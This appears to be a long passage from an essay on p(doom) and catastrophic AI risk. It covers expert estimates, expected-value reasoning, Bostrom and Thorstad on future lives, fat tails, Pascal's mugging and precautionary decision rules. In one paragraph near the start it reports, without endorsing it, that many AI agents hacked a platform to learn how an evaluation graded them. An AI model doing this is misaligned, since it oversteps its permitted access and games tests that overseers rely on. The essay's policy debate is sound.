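In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the critique in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and extended it to the effects of restricting AI. They argued that nobody can reliably measure what society loses when it restricts AI, and that a restriction might make a catastrophe more likely. They therefore prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong, such as early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

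By May 2026 they were more explicit about when precaution is acceptable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that governments may sometimes act on harms that have not yet happened, but requires a stronger justification if the policy also burdens people not directly responsible for the harm or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They regard American export controls on computer chips as a modest intervention, and licences for releasing AI models as a much more serious one. On this view a weak estimate could support a mild policy, which the 2024 essay left less clear.

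Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject of AI safety in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they present their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Such incidents give forecasters evidence they did not have in 2024 about how often agents escape their limits. But like the terrorist attacks titotal discusses, these incidents are many orders of magnitude smaller than extinction.

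### What people use the figures for

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that p(doom) helps anyone decide anything. He notes that people also make forecasts as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can be useless. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers once carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power, but they didn't consider whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles, which mattered far more to their company. Similarly, a government could know that the risk from AI was exactly 10% and still not know which systems to regulate.

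Some people who are very worried about AI also dislike p(doom). Shendruk lists the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's p(doom) as above 95%, but in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* Yudkowsky complains that the number has become "some sort of weird astrological sign" and doesn't help people think about the underlying questions.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay argued that p₀, the probability of catastrophe without a given restriction, is hard to define for AI. A government needs p₀ to judge the restriction. For an asteroid, p₀ is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. For climate change, it is the risk if nobody has any incentive to cut emissions. But AI companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what AI development without any safety work would look like. Two forecasters may therefore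 have different baselines in mind.

### Replies to the critique

Defenders of numerical estimates reply first that people who refuse to give a number still make a judgement about the probability, but hide it. Suppose a restriction would do as much harm as 80,000 deaths, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The restriction's expected benefit equals its harm if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 80,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 1 in 100,000. A government that compares expected harms and rejects the restriction is treating the reduction as smaller than that, even if no official says so. Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind when they write that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Another of their readers asked how they can be confident about that if nobody can forecast such things.

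This reply works against anyone who weighs expected harms, but not against a government that rejects the restriction because it could not publicly defend any reason for imposing it. That government doesn't need a view on whether the reduction is above or below 1 in 100,000.

A second reply is that explicit numbers expose disagreements. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousandth of that, and they cite her remark as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. But without the number, nobody would have noticed how differently she and they understood optimism. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for their p(doom) for this reason. If someone at an AI company answers 80%, there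 is little point in arguing whether AI is dangerous, and the conversation can turn to what that person should do about it.

People can also appear to disagree when they don't, because "p(doom)" has no fixed meaning. As *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out, some of its meanings assume that someone has already built superintelligence. Two people might both put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 20%, and the chance that everyone dies soon after it arrives at 50%. One could report 50%, which assumes superintelligence arrives, and the other 10%, the chance of both events, even though they agree on both estimates.

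The third reply is that an unreliable estimate is not evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone estimates a risk at 0.1%, then admits that the true figure could just as easily be 30 times lower or 30 times higher. The average of 0.0033%, 0.1% and 3% is about 1%, so the expected harm is ten times what the original estimate implied. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that the errors are equally likely in both directions, but they discuss only the reasons why forecasters might aim too high. Forecasters might also aim too low. titotal mentions that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and to avoid distressing information, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor find such reasons less persuasive. They also leave them aside on principle, because they think that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom,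 but that principle is not evidence about the size of the risk.

Ignorance is not evidence of high risk either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He says 5% to avoid sounding overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Unreliable estimates therefore weaken the case for confident restriction as well as for confident inaction.

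### Justifying a policy to people who doubt the estimate

The first reply does little to meet the demand for public justification. It doesn't help people who lose a freedom because of a guess to hear that the opposite policy would also have been a guess. Explicit numbers help more if forecasters publish their reasoning, because the public can then challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for publishing this reasoning, though they think governments should ignore surveys that report only aggregate results.

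The third and most far-reaching reply is that exposing people to risk may need a justification, as restricting a technology does. A person could reasonably object if a company's product put them at risk of death, just as a developer could reasonably object to a ban. But the person would still have to show that the danger is real, because otherwise anyone could stop any technology by alleging a danger.

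A government could also justify a restriction with the sceptics' own figures. The sceptics in the 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, a policy that cut the risk by a tenth would save about a million expected lives. Sceptics who accept the decision premise would have reason to support the policy if it cost less than those lives are worth, even if they don't agree that the risk is as high as 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object, because they think even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high and the restriction might not lower the risk at all. The second objection is about the effectiveness premise, so a better estimate of p(doom) would not answer it.

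How much justification a policy needs also depends on what the government does. A government needs less justification to withhold its own money than to forbid private work. In July 2026, for example, the United States stopped funding several kinds of virus research, although scientists had never agreed on the risk to within a factor of a million.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three known sides has one. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends two further measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence in favour, which is 1/6 here because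 only one of the six sides is known to have a star. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against, which is 4/6 because two sides are known to be blank. The gap between the two, 3/6, is ignorance.

An expert can express all this in three numbers that add up to 1, written [C, N, I]: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there will not, and ignorance. The three measures follow from them:

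belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

Very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability, and experts with the same belief can report different ones:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.0005 / 0.002 = 0.25 |
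| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001 |

The expert in the first row knows everything relevant, so the only uncertainty left is chance. The expert in the second row bases the 25% on 0.4% of the information needed, and only this estimate could change with more research. The last two rows match the probabilities that the concerned group and the sceptics gave at the start of the 2023 study. Lohn uses them to show that the two groups could have agreed completely on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it. The reasons they gave suggest they disagreed about both, but nobody asked them for the extra numbers.

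The probability in the last column also depends on how ignorance is treated. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out, which treats the unseen sides of the die as if they were like the visible ones. Assuming instead that each unseen side has an even chance of a star would give 5/12 for the die and almost 50% for the second row of the table.

Combining experts' opinions is harder still. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, the standard method (Dempster's rule) gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, it gives 4.2% for both. In this second case, Yager's rule counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, so combining the opinions of experts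 who have read the same articles requires a third method, which works more like an average. Lohn calls this variety of methods an important shortcoming. He also warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, particularly after conflicting opinions are combined.

The three numbers are as subjective as any p(doom), so they would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor. But they let an official see whether a figure reflects evidence or a lack of it. Lohn expects that some plausibilities will be alarmingly high and may lead to more aggressive policy. That would repeat the mistake about Yellowstone, because almost any danger that nobody has studied is highly plausible in this sense. Beard and colleagues recommend a simpler practice from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use one set of words for how likely something is and another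 for how confident the authors are.

### Ranges that cannot rank the options

Someone who cannot defend a single number may be able to defend a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, which is called an imprecise probability. A range represents weak evidence more accurately, but it often isn't enough to determine which policy is better.

Suppose a restriction would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people by a tenth. It would save 800,000 expected lives if the risk is 0.1%, and 80 million if the risk is 10%. If the restriction's downsides are equivalent to 500,000 deaths, it is worth having at every probability in that range, whereas at 100 million it is never worth having. At 5 million, it is worth having only if the risk is above 0.625%, which falls within the range. The government then can't decide from the calculation alone, and needs either better evidence or a rule that does not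 depend on the probability.

Widening the range of probabilities to include more people's views settles fewer policy decisions. The expected number of lives saved is 800 at a probability of one in a million and 400 million at 50%, and most serious proposals would cost too much to justify for the first number but not for the second. A narrower range would settle more cases, but someone has to choose its ends, and critics can dispute those as easily as a single number.

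Some comparisons hold even when the range of estimated probabilities is very wide. If two restrictions cost the same, and one cuts the risk by a tenth and the other by a fifth, the second is better at every probability above zero. Similarly, Gryphon could compare modified and natural viruses without knowing the rate of human error, because the same rate applied to both.

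## How large the loss is and whether tiny chances of it should count

Most of the examples so far have set the harm of extinction, H in the inequality for restriction, at about 8 billion deaths. Also counting the people who would never be born makes H far larger, perhaps so large that even an immeasurably small reduction in risk would justify almost any restriction. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, while others think it shows that something is wrong with the count or with multiplying harm by probability.

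### Present lives, money and future lives

Governments often put a monetary value on saving lives to compare it with the costs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. US agencies have generally used $10 million or more. At that price, the death of everyone would cost $80 quadrillion, or more than 600 years of the world's economic output. Nobody could pay that, so the price makes sense only for small changes in risk. It is also too high as a world average, because most people are much poorer than Americans. But even at a tenth of the price, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $8 trillion.

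Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counted future people as well. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at any time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then gains

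10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

expected lives, which is 100 million. Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate. If future minds ran on computers and spread through space, he thinks there could be at least 10⁵² lives. He adds that even if this number had only a 1% chance of being right, a cut of 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives. (His inputs actually give 10³⁰.)

| What counts | Loss in an extinction | Value of a 10⁻⁸ cut in the risk | Value of a cut of 0.1 percentage points |
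|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion lives | 80 lives | 8 million lives |
| The same, at $10 million each | $80 quadrillion | $800 million | $80 trillion |
| Future lives on Earth | 10¹⁶ lives | 100 million lives | 10 trillion lives |
| Future lives in space and on computers | 10⁵² lives | 10⁴⁴ lives | 10⁴⁹ lives |

The choice of row matters most for extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. If only present people count, the loss is 7.92 billion lives in the first war and only 80 million more in the second. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, counting future lives barely changes the total loss if the survivors rebuild.

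Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it is lived, and whether or not the person already exists. Some philosophers think it is good to make people happy but not to create happy people, so a person who is never born loses nothing. Economists often discount later benefits by a fixed percentage each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, 10 million lives begin every year. At a discount rate of 1% a year, all these lives together count for as much as a billion lives today, and the 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is worth 10 lives instead of 100 million. Many philosophers see no reason why a date alone should make suffering or happiness matter less. A less controversial reason to discount the distant future is that humanity may not survive to see it.

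### Thorstad's model

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think the risk of extinction is high should expect less from reducing it than Bostrom's numbers suggest. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, begins with a simple model by Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

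v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

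fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk makes the policy more likely to prevent extinction, but also means that humanity will probably go extinct soon afterwards anyway. Halving the risk therefore gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to Bostrom's calculation, which treats 10⁻⁸ as an increase in the chance that humanity lives out the whole billion years. Even that small a chance of lasting 10 million centuries requires a risk below about two in a million per century, some 90,000 times lower than Ord's one in six. If the risk instead stays at 20% per century, cutting it by 10⁻⁸ in this century alone gains 50 lives on Bostrom's assumption of a billion people, or 400 with today's population. The 400 is five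 times the gain when only people now alive count, whereas including future people in Bostrom's calculation made the loss more than a million times larger.

The same correction changes estimates for particular programmes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. If that risk is 2% per century, they estimate that each year of life saved would cost 12.5 cents. When Thorstad includes the other dangers, for a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme lowers the risk for only one century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best charities in global health. The higher cost is a serious objection for a donor choosing between charities but a weak one for a government, since many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life.

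Assuming that life will improve does not help much if the risk stays high. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk to 18% gains 0.1v when every century is worth v, and 0.5v when each century is worth v more than the last. Even cutting the risk to 18% in every century gains only 0.56v when every century is worth v.

The result changes if the world is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a short dangerous period before a long safe one. These are the gains from a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes:

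| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

Someone who thinks the risk is high and also gives future lives an enormous weight therefore has to believe that the danger will soon fall sharply. *High risk, low reward* finds the usual reasons for believing this weak. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but asteroids are a tiny part of Ord's total, and a few colonists on Mars might not escape a hostile AI. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk fades away. Thorstad replies that in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might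 itself manage the other dangers, as too complicated for the paper. That is a large gap when the technology under debate is AI. The possibility also complicates the case for a permanent ban, which would give up that protection.

### How likely does a safe future have to be?

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) replied that nobody needs to show that a safe future is likely, because one very valuable possibility can dominate the expected value even if it is improbable. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. The gain from a 10% cut is then 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v, which is 17 times the gain in Thorstad's simple model. Ord and colleagues had used the same kind of average for flawed safety arguments.

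Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that nobody has justified the 1% probability. The largest estimates require the risk to be high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a billion years. He sees no reason to give this combination a probability of 1% rather than 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵. People can invent any number of extreme futures, such as one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they exclude each other. Chappell replied in the comments that the 1% was an illustration and that eternal carols are far less credible than a safer future.

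*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead as saying that a very low probability of surviving a billion years would be as overconfident as a very high one. A gradual decline in risk is enough to keep that probability from being very low. Suppose the risk in each century is 10% divided by the century's number, so 10% this century, 5% in the next and 3.3% in the one after. Humanity then has about a 19% chance of lasting a billion years, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 23,000v.

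But this works only if the world becomes safer. If the risk is constant and merely unknown, people who have survived a thousand centuries will also conclude that it is low, yet cutting the first century's risk by a fraction f still gains only fv. That is true for every value of r, and so for any average over them. The cut mostly prevents catastrophe when r is high, and then another catastrophe soon follows.

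Some people who give the distant future great weight still doubt that preventing catastrophe should come first. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. But Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future have a similar expected value. If so, an enormous H also raises the value of what a restriction might displace.

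### Fat tails and unbounded averages

H is also hard to estimate when disasters vary greatly in size. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as adult height, extreme cases are so rare that they hardly affect the average. In a fat-tailed one they can dominate it. Suppose 90% of disasters of some kind kill 1,000 people, 9% kill 10,000, 0.9% kill 100,000, and so on. The average death toll is

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.09 × 10,000 + 0.009 × 100,000 + … = 900 + 900 + 900 + …

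Each step adds another 900, so the average has no limit unless the series stops. If each tenfold larger disaster were 100 times rarer instead of ten times, the terms would shrink and the average would be finite.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb looked for this pattern in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), using 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years. They found that the tail of the death tolls was so fat that the average would be infinite if nothing limited the tolls. World population does limit them, so the true average is finite, but the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to it. In the example above, a series that stops at a billion deaths has an average of about 6,300. Someone who had seen a hundred such disasters would probably have seen none that killed a million people, and would estimate an average less than half the true one. This is a good reason to distrust any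 forecast of pandemic deaths based on a typical outbreak. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because applying it there means extending a curve beyond every recorded case, as with the terrorist attacks that titotal discussed.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails could break cost-benefit analysis altogether. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took rough estimates from 22 studies and put the chance of more than 10°C of warming at about 5%, and of more than 20°C at about 1%, within two centuries or so. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain". His theorem is about that uncertainty, and it has two ingredients:

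- **Nobody knows how widely the outcomes are spread.** With a limited number of observations, there is always some chance that the true spread is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads turns a thin-tailed distribution into a fat-tailed one, however much data people collect.
- **An extra dollar matters more to the poor.** In a standard model, its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a person with a tenth of the income gets 100 times as much from the dollar.

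Weitzman then asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption, for certain, in the future. Write y for the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and f(y) for its probability density. Leaving aside an ordinary discount factor, the answer is the average

∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

As y falls, the first factor grows exponentially, while a fat-tailed f(y) shrinks only as a power of y. For example, suppose η is 2 and f(y) falls with the fifth power of y. Between y = −10 and y = −20, the probability density becomes 32 times smaller, but the value of a dollar becomes 485 million times larger. The average is therefore infinite. This result, called the "dismal theorem", apparently implies that people should give up almost everything they have to protect the future.

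The infinity comes from consumption levels at which nobody could live (y = −10 already means consumption at 1/22,000 of today's level), and Weitzman did not take it literally. He proposed a cap on the value of avoiding the end of civilisation, analogous to the value of a statistical life. The average is then finite, but it depends heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Nordhaus's reply

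Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Another is that the warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide has no upper limit. Nordhaus used ice cores to argue for a limit of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide.

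Nordhaus also looked at how badly economies have collapsed in the past. Suppose a fall in consumption to a tenth of some level is 10ᵃ times rarer than a fall to that level, and makes an extra dollar 10^η times as valuable. The average value of an extra dollar is then finite only if a is greater than η. Using data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, Nordhaus estimated a at 4.2 for large declines and 2.4 for the very worst. He took 3 as a typical value and concluded that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which he thought was more risk aversion than people normally show. But his formula and his estimates use slightly different definitions of a. With a consistent definition the threshold is 3, which is closer to normal risk aversion than he thought. The declines also come from single countries that could trade with the rest of the world, whereas a global catastrophe would leave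 no outside trading partners.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for the debate about restriction is that the theorem does not include policies. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without a restriction, comparing expected losses gives no reason to prefer either. The choice should depend on how much of the tail the restriction removes. In his example, if no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they are.

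Anthoff and Tol later tested the theorem on three widely used models of the costs of climate change. Results from two of the models did not support it, while results from the third did at low discount rates. Anthoff and Tol could not reject the theorem using previously published estimates. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular form he had given them. His basic idea survives the criticism, since even if the expected harm is finite, an analysis that leaves out the worst 1% of outcomes may miss most of it.

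### Pascal's mugging

When H has no limit, a very small probability can determine a decision. Bostrom made fun of this in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue based on an idea by Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a magical reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger offers more. If Pascal gives him a one in a quadrillion chance of telling the truth, and the wallet is worth one happy day, any offer of more than a quadrillion happy days has a higher expected value than keeping the wallet. Pascal hands over the wallet because he maximises expected value.

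Finding bigger promises less believable protects Pascal only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and he would have to be certain that it does. If there is even a tiny chance that the mugger can deliver any amount, some promise will be large enough to give paying the higher expected value. Chappell says he is inclined to dismiss such muggers by giving their claims a vanishingly low credence, but he thinks the prospect of a safer future should not be given such a low credence.

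In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize, at any probability above zero, is better than any modest good that is certain. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard this view is to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a good trade. The next ticket gives 100 years at 99.9% of the previous probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than one time in 10²¹, and will almost certainly die that night.

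Each trade looked sensible, but accepting all of them is fanatical and leads to a result that looks absurd. Refusing at some point means turning down a prize ten times as large to avoid a 0.1% fall in the chance of winning, and a person who is cautious enough would have to refuse even if the prize were a billion times as large. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first. Someone with those preferences could end up paying for a series of trades that leaves them with the ticket they started with.

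Hayden Wilkinson accepts the fanatical option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). If there is an upper limit on how much value can count, he argues, a further gain matters less when the world already contains a lot of value. Whether a gamble is worth taking can then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, and a donor choosing between charities would have a reason to study Egyptology first. Wilkinson thinks this is worse than fanaticism, but he admits that fanaticism is hard to accept too. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that are certain to save a life, or on speculative physics with a minute chance of creating an astronomical amount of happiness. If that amount is large enough, a fanatic has to fund the physics and let the person die.

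Bradley Monton would instead ignore very small probabilities. According to Thorstad, the Marquis de Condorcet put the threshold at about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel at 1 in a million, and Monton at 1 in 2 quadrillion. Someone using Borel's threshold would ignore the CERN group's upper limit of 2 in 100 million for collider risk, but someone using Monton's would not.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up the risks. If a laboratory runs 100,000 experiments, each with a risk just under Condorcet's threshold, it can ignore every one of them and still have a 63% chance of causing the disaster. Adding the experiments' risks together solves the problem here, but someone must still decide which risks to combine. The total risk from one laboratory's experiments might be negligible even if the total from all laboratories is not.

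### When the objection applies to AI

Many estimates for AI are far above all of these thresholds. The LEAP experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5%, and even the sceptics in the 2023 study put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. People don't consider it fanatical to insure a house against a 0.12% chance of fire. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that people sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, although the risk of dying on such a trip is about one in a million.

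A policy can make a minute difference to a risk that is not itself minute. If a restriction lowered the sceptics' 0.12% estimate of extinction risk by one part in ten thousand, the probability would fall by about 1 in 8 million. That is below Borel's threshold, but it would still save almost 1,000 expected lives among people now alive. A rule that ignores unlikely outcomes would count this reduction, because extinction at 0.12% is likely enough to stay in the calculation. The reduction would be excluded by a rule that ignores small chances of making a difference, but that rule would also imply that most voters should not vote.

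Thorstad adds that a probability can become tiny again when the argument depends on several doubtful claims, such as a high risk now, a safe future later and a particular theory of value. This is a strong objection to policies that can be justified only by counting 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² future lives, but the case for reducing risks from AI may not need them. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that spending $1 billion carefully would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending would save an expected 80,000 people alive today, at $12,500 each. This is more than the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life with bed nets, but about 800 times less than the $10 million US agencies use as the value of a life.

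## Deciding without reliable probabilities

Calculating expected harm requires a probability, but for some technologies the published estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) uses Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who might agree to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number.

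Officials don't need an exact probability when a policy is worth having across the whole range of plausible estimates. When the range is too wide for that, they could treat every outcome as equally likely, but the answer would then depend on how they list the outcomes. The chance of catastrophe is 1/2 if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 2/3 if it divides catastrophe into misuse and loss of control. Other decision rules try to avoid probabilities.

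### The parts of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action before anyone has proved that something causes harm. Each version specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what the response should be. The philosopher Steel calls these three elements the "tripod" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the motive for such rules was the experience with substances like asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger until there was proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

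The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992. An earlier version, in the World Charter for Nature, was apparently the first to gain international recognition, according to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). A third came from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin.

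| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | "Potential adverse effects" | People do not fully understand the effects | The activity should not proceed |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Less than "full scientific certainty" is enough | Governments may not use the lack of certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
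| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Less than full proof of cause and effect is enough | Take precautions, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |

The Rio wording rules out only a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. A government that does nothing because the measures cost too much still complies with it. The Wingspread wording requires action, and it omits the words "serious" and "cost-effective".

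Shifting the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a technology is safe. Usually a company may go ahead until someone shows that its product is dangerous, so it may prefer not to investigate closely. Under the Wingspread rule, it must first show that the product is safe, which gives it a reason to investigate. Critics object that nobody can prove safety with certainty. Defenders reply that the developer only has to meet a chosen standard of proof, as opponents do under the usual rule. The effect of the Wingspread rule then depends heavily on that standard, which the Wingspread Statement doesn't specify.

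### Maximin

Maximin is a more exact rule. It tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sven Ove Hansson illustrates it with a lake that seems to be dying. The authorities can add an iron compound, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water, or they can do nothing. Scientists disagree about what would happen. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are:

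| Option | If iron would save the lake | If the lake would recover anyway | If the lake would die anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Under maximin, the choice is to do nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, is to work out how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances, and pick the one for which that gap is smallest. Adding iron is at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing could be 7 points worse than adding iron, so under this rule the choice is to add it. Philosophers have proposed both rules as versions of precaution, but here the two lead to opposite choices.

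Neither rule uses probabilities. That is useful when nobody has any, but it also means that maximin would still say to do nothing if scientists were 99% sure that iron would save the lake. Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to special cases. In his example, option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would choose B. Gardiner adapted the first three of his four conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

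- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets these conditions, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. For AI, the hardest condition to meet is the second, that people care little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A supporter of restriction could answer that no gain can make up for extinction, but people hoping for a cure may not agree that they care little about the gains.

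Sunstein and Steel both also object that Gardiner's version helps only with easy decisions, because nearly every decision rule recommends a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing. Gardiner's version also depends on the precaution working. If a ban might fail because another country builds the technology anyway, extinction is the worst outcome with or without the ban, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

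Economists have long objected that maximin implies infinite aversion to risk. The rule would reject an option with a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of disaster in favour of one that is nearly certain to be miserable. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities that people lack under complete uncertainty, but he thinks such uncertainty is rare.

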